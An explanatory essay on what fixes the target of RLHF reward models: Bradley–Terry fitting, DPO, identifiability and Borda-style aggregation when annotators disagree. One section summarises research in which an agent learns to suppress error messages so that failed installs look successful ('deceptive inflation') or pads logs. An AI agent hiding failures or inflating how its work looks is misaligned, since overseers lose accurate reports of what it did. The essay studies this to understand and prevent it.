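# What Fixes the Target of a Learned Reward Model: the Training Data or the Aggregation Procedure

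## What is a reward model, and what is its target?

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number scoring how good the response is. AI developers fit the function to people's judgements of model outputs, then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers use it where nobody can write a test for a good answer. A program can check a sum or run code, but it can't settle which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. Lambert gives the poems as an example in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF.

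People will disagree about the poems, but a reward model still gives each one a single number. That number depends on who judged the poems and how their verdicts were combined. How much each of these affects the number matters in practice, because the number is the only information about the judges' opinions that the language model learns from.

### The pipeline

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form, using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. One neural network learned a reward function from these choices while another, the policy (the system that acts), learned to maximise that reward. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a backflip, which is hard to write a reward for by hand.

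Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, then OpenAI's large language model, to produce InstructGPT. Other researchers had already used the method for narrower tasks such as summarising text. InstructGPT's prompts were mostly whatever OpenAI's customers had typed.

About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Models trained this way then produced several responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a contractor ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Ouyang and colleagues fitted the reward model, a network with six billion parameters, to these comparisons. In the last step, the policy (the language model being trained) answered fresh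 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the policy near its starting point, since a policy that moves far enough away will produce answers that score well without being good. No one judged answers during this step, so the contractors' rankings affected the policy only through the reward model.

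By 2026, human comparisons were one of several training signals. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on automatically checked or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of training. According to NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the company's engineers ran both kinds of training at once on one large open model, sending each sample either to a verifier, such as a set of tests for a program, or to a reward model. They also trained a specialist "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF and partly on newly collected preferences, and the final model learned from it alongside teachers for reasoning, coding and vision. Prompts assigned to the alignment teacher made up 20% of the first round of learning from the teachers and 30% of the second.

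The reward model in the Nemotron family is a language model that reasons before it scores. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it reads two responses side by side and scores both, using written principles if the developers supply them and general helpfulness otherwise. An earlier version, in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), learned from synthetic safety examples and human preference data, including votes from the public comparison site Arena. Because the model reads two responses together, the score of one can depend on the other. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, the engineers compared each of the policy's responses with a fixed response from another model, Gemma 4, instead of with the policy's other responses. They also replaced the overall verdict with the mean of the scores on separate rubrics. Either change can alter the reward without new human labels.

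Other developers rely more on written principles. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles and a language model that has read some of them chooses between two responses in place of a human annotator. Anthropic says in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it aimed training after the initial stage at the values in such a constitution, and that crowd workers still help improve its models through "preference selection".

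### From comparisons to numbers

A comparison records which response won and nothing about by how much. To turn wins into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B, given prompt x, at

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

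where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give a chance of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts who will win.

Fitting then means choosing r so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. Each comparison, with winner w and loser l, contributes the logistic loss

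$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,w) - r(x,l)\big)$$

and training lowers the average. The loss is close to zero when the winner already has a much higher reward, and it grows roughly in step with the gap when the order is wrong.

Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B on one prompt, and 70 prefer A. Let d be the reward gap r(x,A) − r(x,B). The average loss is −0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log σ(−d), and its slope is σ(d) − 0.7. The loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.7, so d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

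Those votes could have come from 70 people who consistently prefer A and 30 who consistently prefer B, or from 100 people who share the same mild leaning and each pick A with probability 0.7. The fitted gap is 0.85 either way, because the loss depends only on the tally. Conitzer and colleagues point out that RLHF methods assume a single true reward with noise on top, which matches the second case. If the judges really differ, the same fit implicitly aggregates their preferences, in a rather opaque way. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had a single labeller, so the labels could not show which pairs people would have disagreed on.

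The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any prediction. Developers set the overall level by convention. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' own example answers had an average reward of zero.

A separate reward model turns out to be optional. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the last step of the pipeline, which maximises expected reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from a reference policy π_ref. That problem has an exact solution: the best policy π gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

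$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

and the last term cancels as soon as one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. So the difference can go straight into the logistic loss:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l \mid x)}\right)$$

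Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the language model on this loss, using the same comparisons, so the policy also serves as its own reward model. The 70–30 split still produces a reward gap of 0.85, so DPO still aggregates the comparisons without a separate reward model. Even a modest gap can have a large effect on the policy. In the solution above, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A against B by (7/3)^(1/β), which is nearly 4,800 for β = 0.1.

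### The target and its five inputs

With 100 annotators, the count for A might have been 65 or 75 by luck. The standard error of the fitted gap is about 0.22. With 10,000 annotators it falls to 0.02, and as labels pile up the gap settles down. The reward function that the whole fit settles on is the target, meaning the reward function that a training procedure would converge to with unlimited data of the kind it collects. In symbols it is the function r in a set F that minimises the expected loss

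$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,A,B)\sim\rho}\Big[p(A \succ B \mid x)\,\ell\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big) + p(B \succ A \mid x)\,\ell\big(r(x,B)-r(x,A)\big)\Big]$$

Here ρ is the comparison distribution, the probabilities with which prompts and pairs of responses come up for judgement. The share of judgements that favour A over B is p, and ℓ is the loss, in the standard case −log σ. F is the function class, the set of reward functions that the network can represent. Two more inputs are hidden inside p: who the annotators are, and the elicitation, meaning the wording, instructions, scale and interface through which they answer. (If everybody prefers A, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens and no finite minimum exists. Something else, such as a limit on the network or on training time, has to stop it.)

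InstructGPT's annotators were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they had passed a screening test that included spotting harmful content. Exchanging people within that pool made little difference. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on choices from four fifths of the annotators, the models predicted 72.4% of those annotators' choices and 69.6% of the remaining fifth's. This is weak evidence about people outside the pool, because the same hiring process selected all the annotators.

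The comparison distribution came from OpenAI's customers and from the responses its models happened to produce. For most of the project, those customers had joined through a waitlist that began with OpenAI's own employees. Christiano and colleagues instead chose comparisons deliberately, showing people the pairs on which the predictions of several copies of the reward network differed most. On some tasks, this made the results worse.

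OpenAI's team asked labelers to put helpfulness first when it collected training labels, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so a response could rank well under one standard and badly under the other. Smaller choices, such as the rating scale, also affect the labels. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that allows a tie with an eight-point scale that makes the labeler favor one response.

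The loss involves choices that its standard formula does not show. Christiano and colleagues assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. That assumption raises the fitted gap for the 70–30 split from 0.85 to 0.96, because some of the 30 dissenting votes now count as random answers. They also treated a tie as half a vote each way and discarded pairs that the annotator could not compare. Ouyang and colleagues divided each prompt's loss by its number of comparisons. Otherwise, a prompt with nine ranked responses would have counted six times as much as a prompt with four.

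The InstructGPT reward model's function class was limited to functions of a prompt and a response, so however large the network was, it could not return one score for the 70 and a different score for the 30. The judge's identity is an example of hidden context, something that affects the judgement but is not an input to the reward model.

None of this guarantees that the target matches the intended target, which is what the designers wanted. For InstructGPT, the intended target was the user's intention, but the contractors were not the users and had to guess that intention from the prompt. InstructGPT also tended to hedge on questions with a plain answer, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had instructed the contractors to reward epistemic humility. If so, training on ten times as many labels collected under the same instructions would have produced the hedging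 more reliably.

The trained reward model differs from both the target and the intended target, because developers fit it to finite data with an imperfect optimiser. More data brings the model closer to the target but does not bring the target closer to the intended target. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) similarly divide preference learning into the problem of generalising from recorded judgements to new responses and the problem of deciding how to aggregate conflicting judgements. They find that research has focused almost entirely on generalising.

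### Two answers, and two senses of "the data"

One answer is that the training data fix the target. The logistic loss contains nothing about goldfish or poetry. If the votes were reversed, so that 70 people preferred B, the fitted gap would become −0.85. With only two responses to compare, any sensible method that counts votes equally would rank the majority's choice first, and the assumption about random answers above changed the size of the gap but not its sign. On this view, the procedure summarises what people said, as an average summarises a column of figures, and anyone who dislikes the result should ask different people or ask them more carefully.

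The rival answer is that the procedure determines what the summary means, and it is strongest when there are three or more responses. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, and three rules pick different winners from the same ballots. The Borda count, which awards points by position, puts C first. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and counts again, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which follows the majority on each pair and drops the narrowest majority when the majorities form a cycle, puts B first. A reward model fitted to conflicting comparisons also resolves them by some rule. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* links DPO to the Borda count and calls the choice of method a value judgement in itself. A defender of the data can fairly reply that the 23 ballots were constructed, and that the rule matters only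 when real annotators disagree in such patterns.

Part of the disagreement is about what "the data" means. It can mean the recorded labels, which for InstructGPT were prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. It can also mean the decisions that produced those labels. Ouyang and colleagues take this wider view when they ask whom they aligned their model to. Their answer includes the paid contractors who followed written instructions, the researchers who wrote those instructions and the customers who supplied the prompts. In this wider sense, "the data" covers the annotators, the comparison distribution and the elicitation, which leaves only the loss and the function class to the procedure. This makes the claim that the data fix the target much easier to defend, but largely because it counts many of the designers' choices as data.

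The recorded labels can already be partly aggregated. Suppose a labelling firm shows each pair to three people and delivers only the majority's choice. If 70% of its pool prefer A, a majority of three will pick A 78.4% of the time, and the fitted gap rises from 0.85 to 1.29. The voting rule has changed the target before training begins, and the developer receives only the final labels, not the individual votes.

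## Could unlimited comparisons from one person settle the target?

Disagreement between annotators is the obvious reason to doubt that data alone can fix a target. To remove it, suppose a single annotator with stable tastes judges every pair of responses to a prompt, as many times as the developers like. If the Bradley–Terry model describes this person correctly, the comparisons settle almost everything that matters about the target.

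The logistic function is one-to-one, so each choice probability corresponds to exactly one reward gap. If an annotator picks A over B 70% of the time, A's reward is 0.85 higher than B's. If the same person picks B over C 60% of the time, B's reward is 0.41 higher than C's. A's reward must then be 1.25 higher than C's, and the annotator should pick A over C 78% of the time. Setting one response's reward therefore determines the reward of every response linked to it by a chain of comparisons. A constant for each prompt remains undetermined, because annotators never compare answers to different prompts.

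*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the total reward of each course of behaviour up to a constant (the total reward is "identifiable up to a constant"), and therefore determine the best policy. The constant is harmless, because it changes neither the best answer nor the best policy under a drift penalty.

### What each kind of data leaves open

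Lang and colleagues take the result from *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023), which works out what several kinds of data can reveal about a reward function. That paper treats a kind of data as a function that turns a reward function into observations. If two reward functions produce the same observations, no amount of that data can tell them apart. Whether this matters depends on how the reward function will be used. A developer who only wants the best policy can pick any of the indistinguishable reward functions if they all lead to the same best policy.

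Their setting covers more than single answers. An agent moves through a series of states and earns a reward at each step, and an annotator compares whole trajectories (runs from start to finish) or fragments of them. For a language model, the steps could be the words of an answer or the actions it takes as a software agent.

| Data, in unlimited supply | What it leaves open about the reward | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
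|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards for steps that cannot happen | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping; rewards for steps the agent cannot reach | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the above, plus the scale of the reward | Not always |
| Choices between gambles over trajectories | Potential shaping; scale; rewards for unreachable steps | Yes |
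| Demonstrations by an optimal agent | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |

"Noisy" here means that the errors follow the Bradley–Terry curve. Potential shaping adds a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves, so the bonuses add up to a constant over a whole trajectory. For a chatbot, comparisons of whole answers cannot show how much of the reward comes from the first sentence and how much from the last, but this does not change which answer is best.

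An annotator who makes mistakes is more informative than one who doesn't, because someone who never errs picks A every time, whether A is slightly better or vastly better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows why this can matter. A safe action yields a reward of 0, and a risky one has equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. An errorless annotator ranks the prize above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, whether the prize is worth 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is worth more than 10.

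The sizes of the gaps in reward between answers come entirely from the pattern of the annotator's mistakes. Skalse and colleagues warn that inferring sizes this way depends very heavily on the precise form of those mistakes, and that many other kinds of error would not reveal sizes at all. A developer who wanted only the single best answer to each prompt would need only the order of the answers. But the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model makes the sizes matter, because it weighs each gap in reward against how far the model must move.

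### What the annotator is judging

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people comparing two short clips prefer the one with more reward. Knox and colleagues doubt that people judge this way. In one of their examples, a car in the first clip speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while a car in the second scrapes the wall as it escapes a crash. The first clip contains more reward because the crash comes after it ends, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

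Their alternative is regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big[\text{reward during the clip} + V(\text{end})\big]$$

where V is the reward still obtainable from a state by acting optimally. The car facing the wall has a terrible end state, so its regret is high.

Knox and colleagues prove that choices based on summed reward can fail to identify the best policy in three situations. The first is the case of the errorless annotator and the gamble. The second is a task that can end early. Adding 2 to the reward of every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but it can turn a penalty of 1 per step into a bonus of 1, and an agent that hurried to its goal will then avoid reaching it. The third is when each clip is a single step, because comparing such clips gives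 no information about how much later rewards should count relative to immediate ones. Choices based on regret identify the best policy in all three situations, assuming annotators can recognise optimal behaviour.

To see which model fits people better, the researchers taught online workers a delivery game with payoffs in dollars and asked them to compare short stretches of driving. Across 1,812 preferences from 50 people, the regret model had an average logistic loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model assigned a typical choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward. People seem to consider more than what happens in the clip, although neither model explains much of what they chose. Training on the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often when datasets were small, but both models produced it when datasets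 were large.

This dispute mostly doesn't affect ordinary chatbot comparisons. Knox and colleagues note that the two models coincide when both segments start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. Two complete answers to one prompt roughly meet these conditions. The dispute does matter when an annotator judges one turn of a longer conversation, or an hour of an agent's work on a week-long task.

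### When the annotator sees only part of what happened

An annotator may also judge the right thing but from incomplete evidence. In the model that Lang and colleagues analyse, the annotator sees a log of each run, forms a belief about what the agent did, and compares the runs by the reward they would expect under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, standard training recovers how good each run looks to the annotator, and the policy learns to maximise that.

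Their main example is an agent that installs two software packages and can suppress error messages. When the second package is missing from the log, the annotator has to guess whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the failure. If the annotator thinks hiding is unlikely, the agent scores best by hiding failures. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the policy scores higher by making people overestimate its results. They call the opposite problem overjustification. In their second example, an agent that works quietly gets too little credit from a suspicious annotator, so it learns to print long logs that the annotator would rather not read. Suppose one policy looks best but isn't, and the truly best policy doesn't look best. They prove that the policy that looks best must then show at least one of these faults, provided that the same events always produce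 the same log.

Developers who knew exactly what the annotator believed could sometimes correct for those beliefs. The choices and beliefs together determine the reward up to a constant in the example with the long logs, but not in the example with the hidden errors. There, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so developers can infer only an average of the two outcomes' values from the choices. Simulations with known beliefs matched this analysis fairly well. Standard training missed the best policy in all four test cases, and the corrected version found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

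### Preferences and mistakes

Each of these results assumes a model of the annotator and shows what can be inferred from the choices given that model. It would be better to learn the model from the same choices, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is impossible, even for an observer who can predict everything a person will do.

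They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. The observer sees only the behaviour, and for any reward function, some planner produces exactly that behaviour. For example, the planner could ignore the reward and simply do what the person did. The same problem arises for a single comparison. A 70% preference for A fits a reward gap of 0.85 in a person who tends to choose better answers and a gap of −0.85 in one who tends to choose worse answers equally well.

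The usual scientific preference for the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that several absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. In one, the person perfectly maximises a reward that equals 1 for whatever the person does. In another, the person perfectly minimises the negative of that reward. In a third, the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which every explanation has to contain in some form. Reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible account of the same person also produces an explanation that is only a few characters longer.

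The proofs assume a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible account is much longer than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify details such as how far an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Even without that claim, the upside-down account is a problem, because preferring shorter explanations does not help us distinguish it from the right one.

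The usual reply is that nobody needs to start without assumptions. *It is perfectly valid for programmers to use their own assumptions*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, proposes assuming that human values are simple and that people are quite good at acting on them. The second assumption matters more, because it rules out a person who wants the opposite of everything they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann are also hopeful, and expect that a few minimal assumptions plus enough data might be sufficient. But they deny that the assumptions themselves could come from observation.

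Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that under conditions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. They also prove that without those conditions, a small bias chosen by an adversary can make the reward arbitrarily wrong. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which wrongly assuming the standard noisy-but-rational model did far more damage than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward without noticing a larger one further off, and inference under the standard model will assign the two nearly the same value. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect every practical model of human behaviour to stay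 somewhat wrong, so the error in the inferred reward depends heavily on which of Hong and Bhatia's two cases is typical.

### Limited attention

A natural, modest assumption about comparisons is that an annotator picks the better response more often than not. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that standard training can get the ranking wrong even when this assumption holds for every pair.

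Xing starts from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only as far as it repays the effort. A simplified equation inspired by the theory gives the log-odds of a choice, meaning the logarithm of the chance of picking A divided by the chance of picking B:

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \eta_{AB} + a_{AB}\,(R_A - R_B)$$

R is the reward the annotator would assign after weighing everything relevant. The nonnegative multiplier a is how much attention the annotator gives this pair. The default term η covers influences unrelated to the true gap, such as the order of the answers or a familiar format. Bradley–Terry is the special case with η = 0 and a = 1 for every pair.

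A near-even split can therefore mean that two answers are close in quality, or that they differ a lot but the difference got little attention. A gap of 0.3 with full attention produces a 57% preference, and so does a gap of 3 with attention of 0.1. The second pair might be a sound answer and a fluent one with a serious error that takes an hour to find. Standard training assigns both pairs a gap of 0.3.

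Xing also gives an exact test of whether any single score can reproduce a set of choices. The test sums the log-odds around a loop of comparisons, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. If each log-odds is a difference between two scores, the scores cancel and the sum is zero. Conversely, if the sum is zero around every loop, a score exists, and it is unique up to a constant when comparisons link all the responses. Choices made with equal attention to every pair pass the test, since equal attention only rescales the reward. Choices shaped by a default that works like a bonus attached to each response also pass. For example, if an annotator favours bullet points by a fixed amount, a single score fits the choices perfectly, but it includes the bonus for bullet points. Passing the test is therefore no evidence that the score measures what the annotator would want on reflection.

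Attention that varies from pair to pair generally does not meet the condition. In Xing's example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, there are no defaults, and the annotator sees each pair equally often. The table uses one of the scales at which Xing reports the result holds, and its last column comes from solving the standard fit.

| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log-odds | Annotator picks the better one | Fitted model predicts |
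|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The annotator favours the better response in every row. But the log-odds around the loop sum to 2 rather than zero, so no set of scores fits every comparison. Training produces a compromise of about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and zero for C, which wrongly ranks B first. More labels would only make this ranking more certain. B gets a high reward because its advantage over C is obvious, while its flaws relative to A are hard to see.

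It is tempting to blame the Bradley–Terry formula and fit attention and defaults as well. Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate them. Pick any rewards and any attention levels, then set each default to whatever is left over:

$$\eta_{AB} = \log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} - a_{AB}\,(R_A - R_B)$$

The result matches the data exactly, so neither a larger network nor a billion more comparisons can rule it out. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applied directly to reward models, with attention and defaults replacing the planner.

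The second part of the proof shows that, without defaults, any rewards that agree with the direction of every preference will fit the choices, given suitable attention levels. The choices therefore determine the ranking of the responses but not the sizes of the rewards. In the three-response example, reading off the winner of each pair gives the right ranking, but the logistic fit does not recover it. With unrestricted defaults, no method can recover even the ranking. So the case for one annotator's data depends heavily on whether developers can rule out defaults, and they would have to do that with something other than the choices, such as an experiment that swaps the order of the answers.

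Xing looked for evidence that real choices fail the loop test in 57,477 votes between pairs of language models on the comparison site Chatbot Arena. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The part of the log-odds that no single score can represent made up 4.2% of their total squared size. Chance produces some of this, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets in which a single score was correct. The share averaged 2.5% in those datasets, and fewer than one in a hundred reached 4.2%.

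That is decent evidence against a single score, but the misfit is tiny, at 0.0034 bits per vote before any correction for noise. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakens the result to p = 0.06. The result is also weak evidence about a single annotator, because the votes come from many people and many prompts, and Xing acknowledges that pooling can create loops even if attention plays no role.

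Another of Xing's datasets does follow individuals. In an earlier experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the true gap between the options was known each time. The same gap changed some people's log-odds of choosing the closer bar six times as much as others'. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, and averaged 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps.

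Xing suggests that annotation platforms release the decision times they already typically record, to help distinguish close pairs from hard ones. Decision times may be less informative for essays than for tilted bars, because an annotator who overlooks a subtle error can decide just as quickly as one who sees an obvious difference.

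## What does standard training compute when annotators disagree?

Even if a separate score fits each annotator's choices exactly, no single score will generally fit all their choices together. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves this for people who each follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly but have different rewards. Training returns a single score anyway. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that, with enough comparisons spread evenly over the pairs, this score ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the other responses. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed ranking by this score as a voting rule in the 18th century.

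### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat disagreement as the effect of hidden context, the influences on a judgement that the reward model cannot see. In their analysis, a response a has a utility u(a, z), meaning how good it is when the hidden context is z. The annotator picks the response with the higher utility and splits ties evenly. The training data contain only the pooled result,

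$$p(a \succ b) = P_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}P_z\big[u(a,z) = u(b,z)\big]$$

where the probability is over everything that z could be.

Besides the annotator's identity, z can be the day of the week, if that affects what people want, or a passing error of judgement. A single noisy annotator is a special case in which z is that person's state of mind at the time.

Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to annotators. Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset contains some comparisons in which people chose the more helpful response and others in which they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained reward models on the original labels, but the models could infer the standard from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to elicit bad behaviour. To hide the standard, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random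 half of the data by the opposite standard. They then tested reward models on pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply.

| Labels used in training | Prefers the harmful reply to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful reply to a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

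The pooled model kept most of the helpfulness but preferred the harmful reply about seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness alone, a trade-off that nobody chose explicitly. The experiment shows that pooling produces a compromise, but it does not test whether that compromise follows the Borda score. The relabelling also added noise, since GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time when applying the same standard.

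### Why the rewards follow the Borda score

The proof takes two steps. With two responses and a 70–30 split, the slope of the loss was σ(d) − 0.7, the predicted share minus the actual share. With more responses, changing the reward of a affects every comparison that involves a, so the slopes add up. At the minimum they must sum to zero, which gives

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a \succ b)$$

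The left side is the number of wins the fitted model predicts for a if a is compared once with every other response. The right side is the number it actually gets on average. Training makes these totals equal for every response, even when the model's predictions for individual pairs are wrong.

Suppose response a has a higher reward than response b. The model then predicts that a will do better than b against any third response and will win more than half of its comparisons with b. So a has more predicted wins than b, and since predicted and actual totals are equal, a also has more actual wins. Two responses with equal rewards must have equal totals. The rewards therefore rank the responses in the same order as their win totals, and so in the same order as their Borda scores, which are the win totals divided by the number of opponents.

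The argument depends on three conditions:

- **Every pair comes up equally often.** Otherwise the totals count some opponents more than others, and the order can change.
- **The data are unlimited.** With a finite sample, the rewards follow the Borda scores of that sample, which may differ from those of the population.
- **The function class is unrestricted.** The proof changes one response's reward while holding the others still, but a real network uses the same weights to score everything.

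The minimum must also exist. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) give the standard condition in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*: however the responses are divided into two groups, each group must win at least one comparison against the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid the need for this condition by adding a small penalty on large rewards, which does not affect the order of the responses.

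Real preference datasets don't meet these conditions exactly. Developers often have only a few responses per prompt and one judgement per pair, and rely on the network to generalise from other prompts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the theorem as a way to isolate the aggregation step from these complications. The theorem shows what the loss alone does with disagreement.

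Direct preference optimisation gives the same order. Shirali and colleagues prove that it raises probability most, relative to the reference policy, for the responses with the highest Borda scores.

### Three responses and two groups

Suppose annotators compare three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, and 55% of them rank A over B over C while the other 45% rank B over C over A. Everyone answers consistently, and each pair comes up equally often.

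| Response | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | −0.99 |

(The rewards set A at zero, since only differences matter. They are finite even though everyone prefers B to C, because C sometimes beats A and A sometimes beats B.)

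A majority puts A first, so A beats each rival in a head-to-head vote and is the Condorcet winner. But training gives B the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that 37% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer A to C, when the true figure is 55% for both. It also predicts that 82% prefer B to C, when everyone does.

Each prediction is wrong by about 18 percentage points, but the errors cancel in the totals. The model predicts too few wins for A against B and too many against C, so A's total is correct at 1.10 wins out of two. More labels won't correct the 37%, because the fit already matches everything the loss requires.

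At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of B against A by about 200.

There is a case for B as the winner, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 45% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support, so it tends to pick compromises and mark down polarising responses. They also report the classic complaint that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Whether B is a good compromise or just bland depends on its content and how much people care, which the comparisons do not record.

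Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also gives annotators a reason to lie. A's supporters all prefer B to C, but B is A's only serious rival. If about two thirds of them claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda score would fall below 0.55 and A would come first. They would need to know roughly how everyone else was voting, and paid annotators who work separately usually don't know that.

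### What happens to strong preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a second way to write the Borda score, which shows what each person contributes to it:

$$\text{Borda}(a) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u(a,z))\big]$$

Here F_z(u(a,z)) is the percentile of response a for a person with hidden context z, meaning the share of the other responses that this person considers worse than a, with ties counting half. (The original version also compares each response with itself, which changes the scores but not their order.) The Borda score is the average of these percentiles over people. Average utility omits F_z and averages the utilities themselves.

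In the example, B is at the 50th percentile for 55% of people and at the 100th for 45%, so its average is 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.725. A is at the 100th percentile for 55% and at zero for the rest, so its average is 0.55. The smaller group prevails because it ranks C between B and A, so its preference for B over A counts for 100 percentile points per person, while the larger group's preference for A over B counts for only 50. The number of responses ranked between A and B is used as a proxy for how strongly people prefer one to the other. It may be a poor proxy, because the 45% might barely care which of the three responses they get.

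A percentile can't exceed 100, so someone whose life depends on a response adds no more to its score than someone who likes it slightly better than the other responses. If utilities have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, percentiles change quickly in the middle and slowly at both ends, so a difference in utility between two ordinary responses affects the score much more than the same difference between a good response and an extraordinarily good one.

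The researchers' main example is a chatbot that helps American high school students apply to college. The company behind it asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but badly hurts the students who need the grant to afford college.

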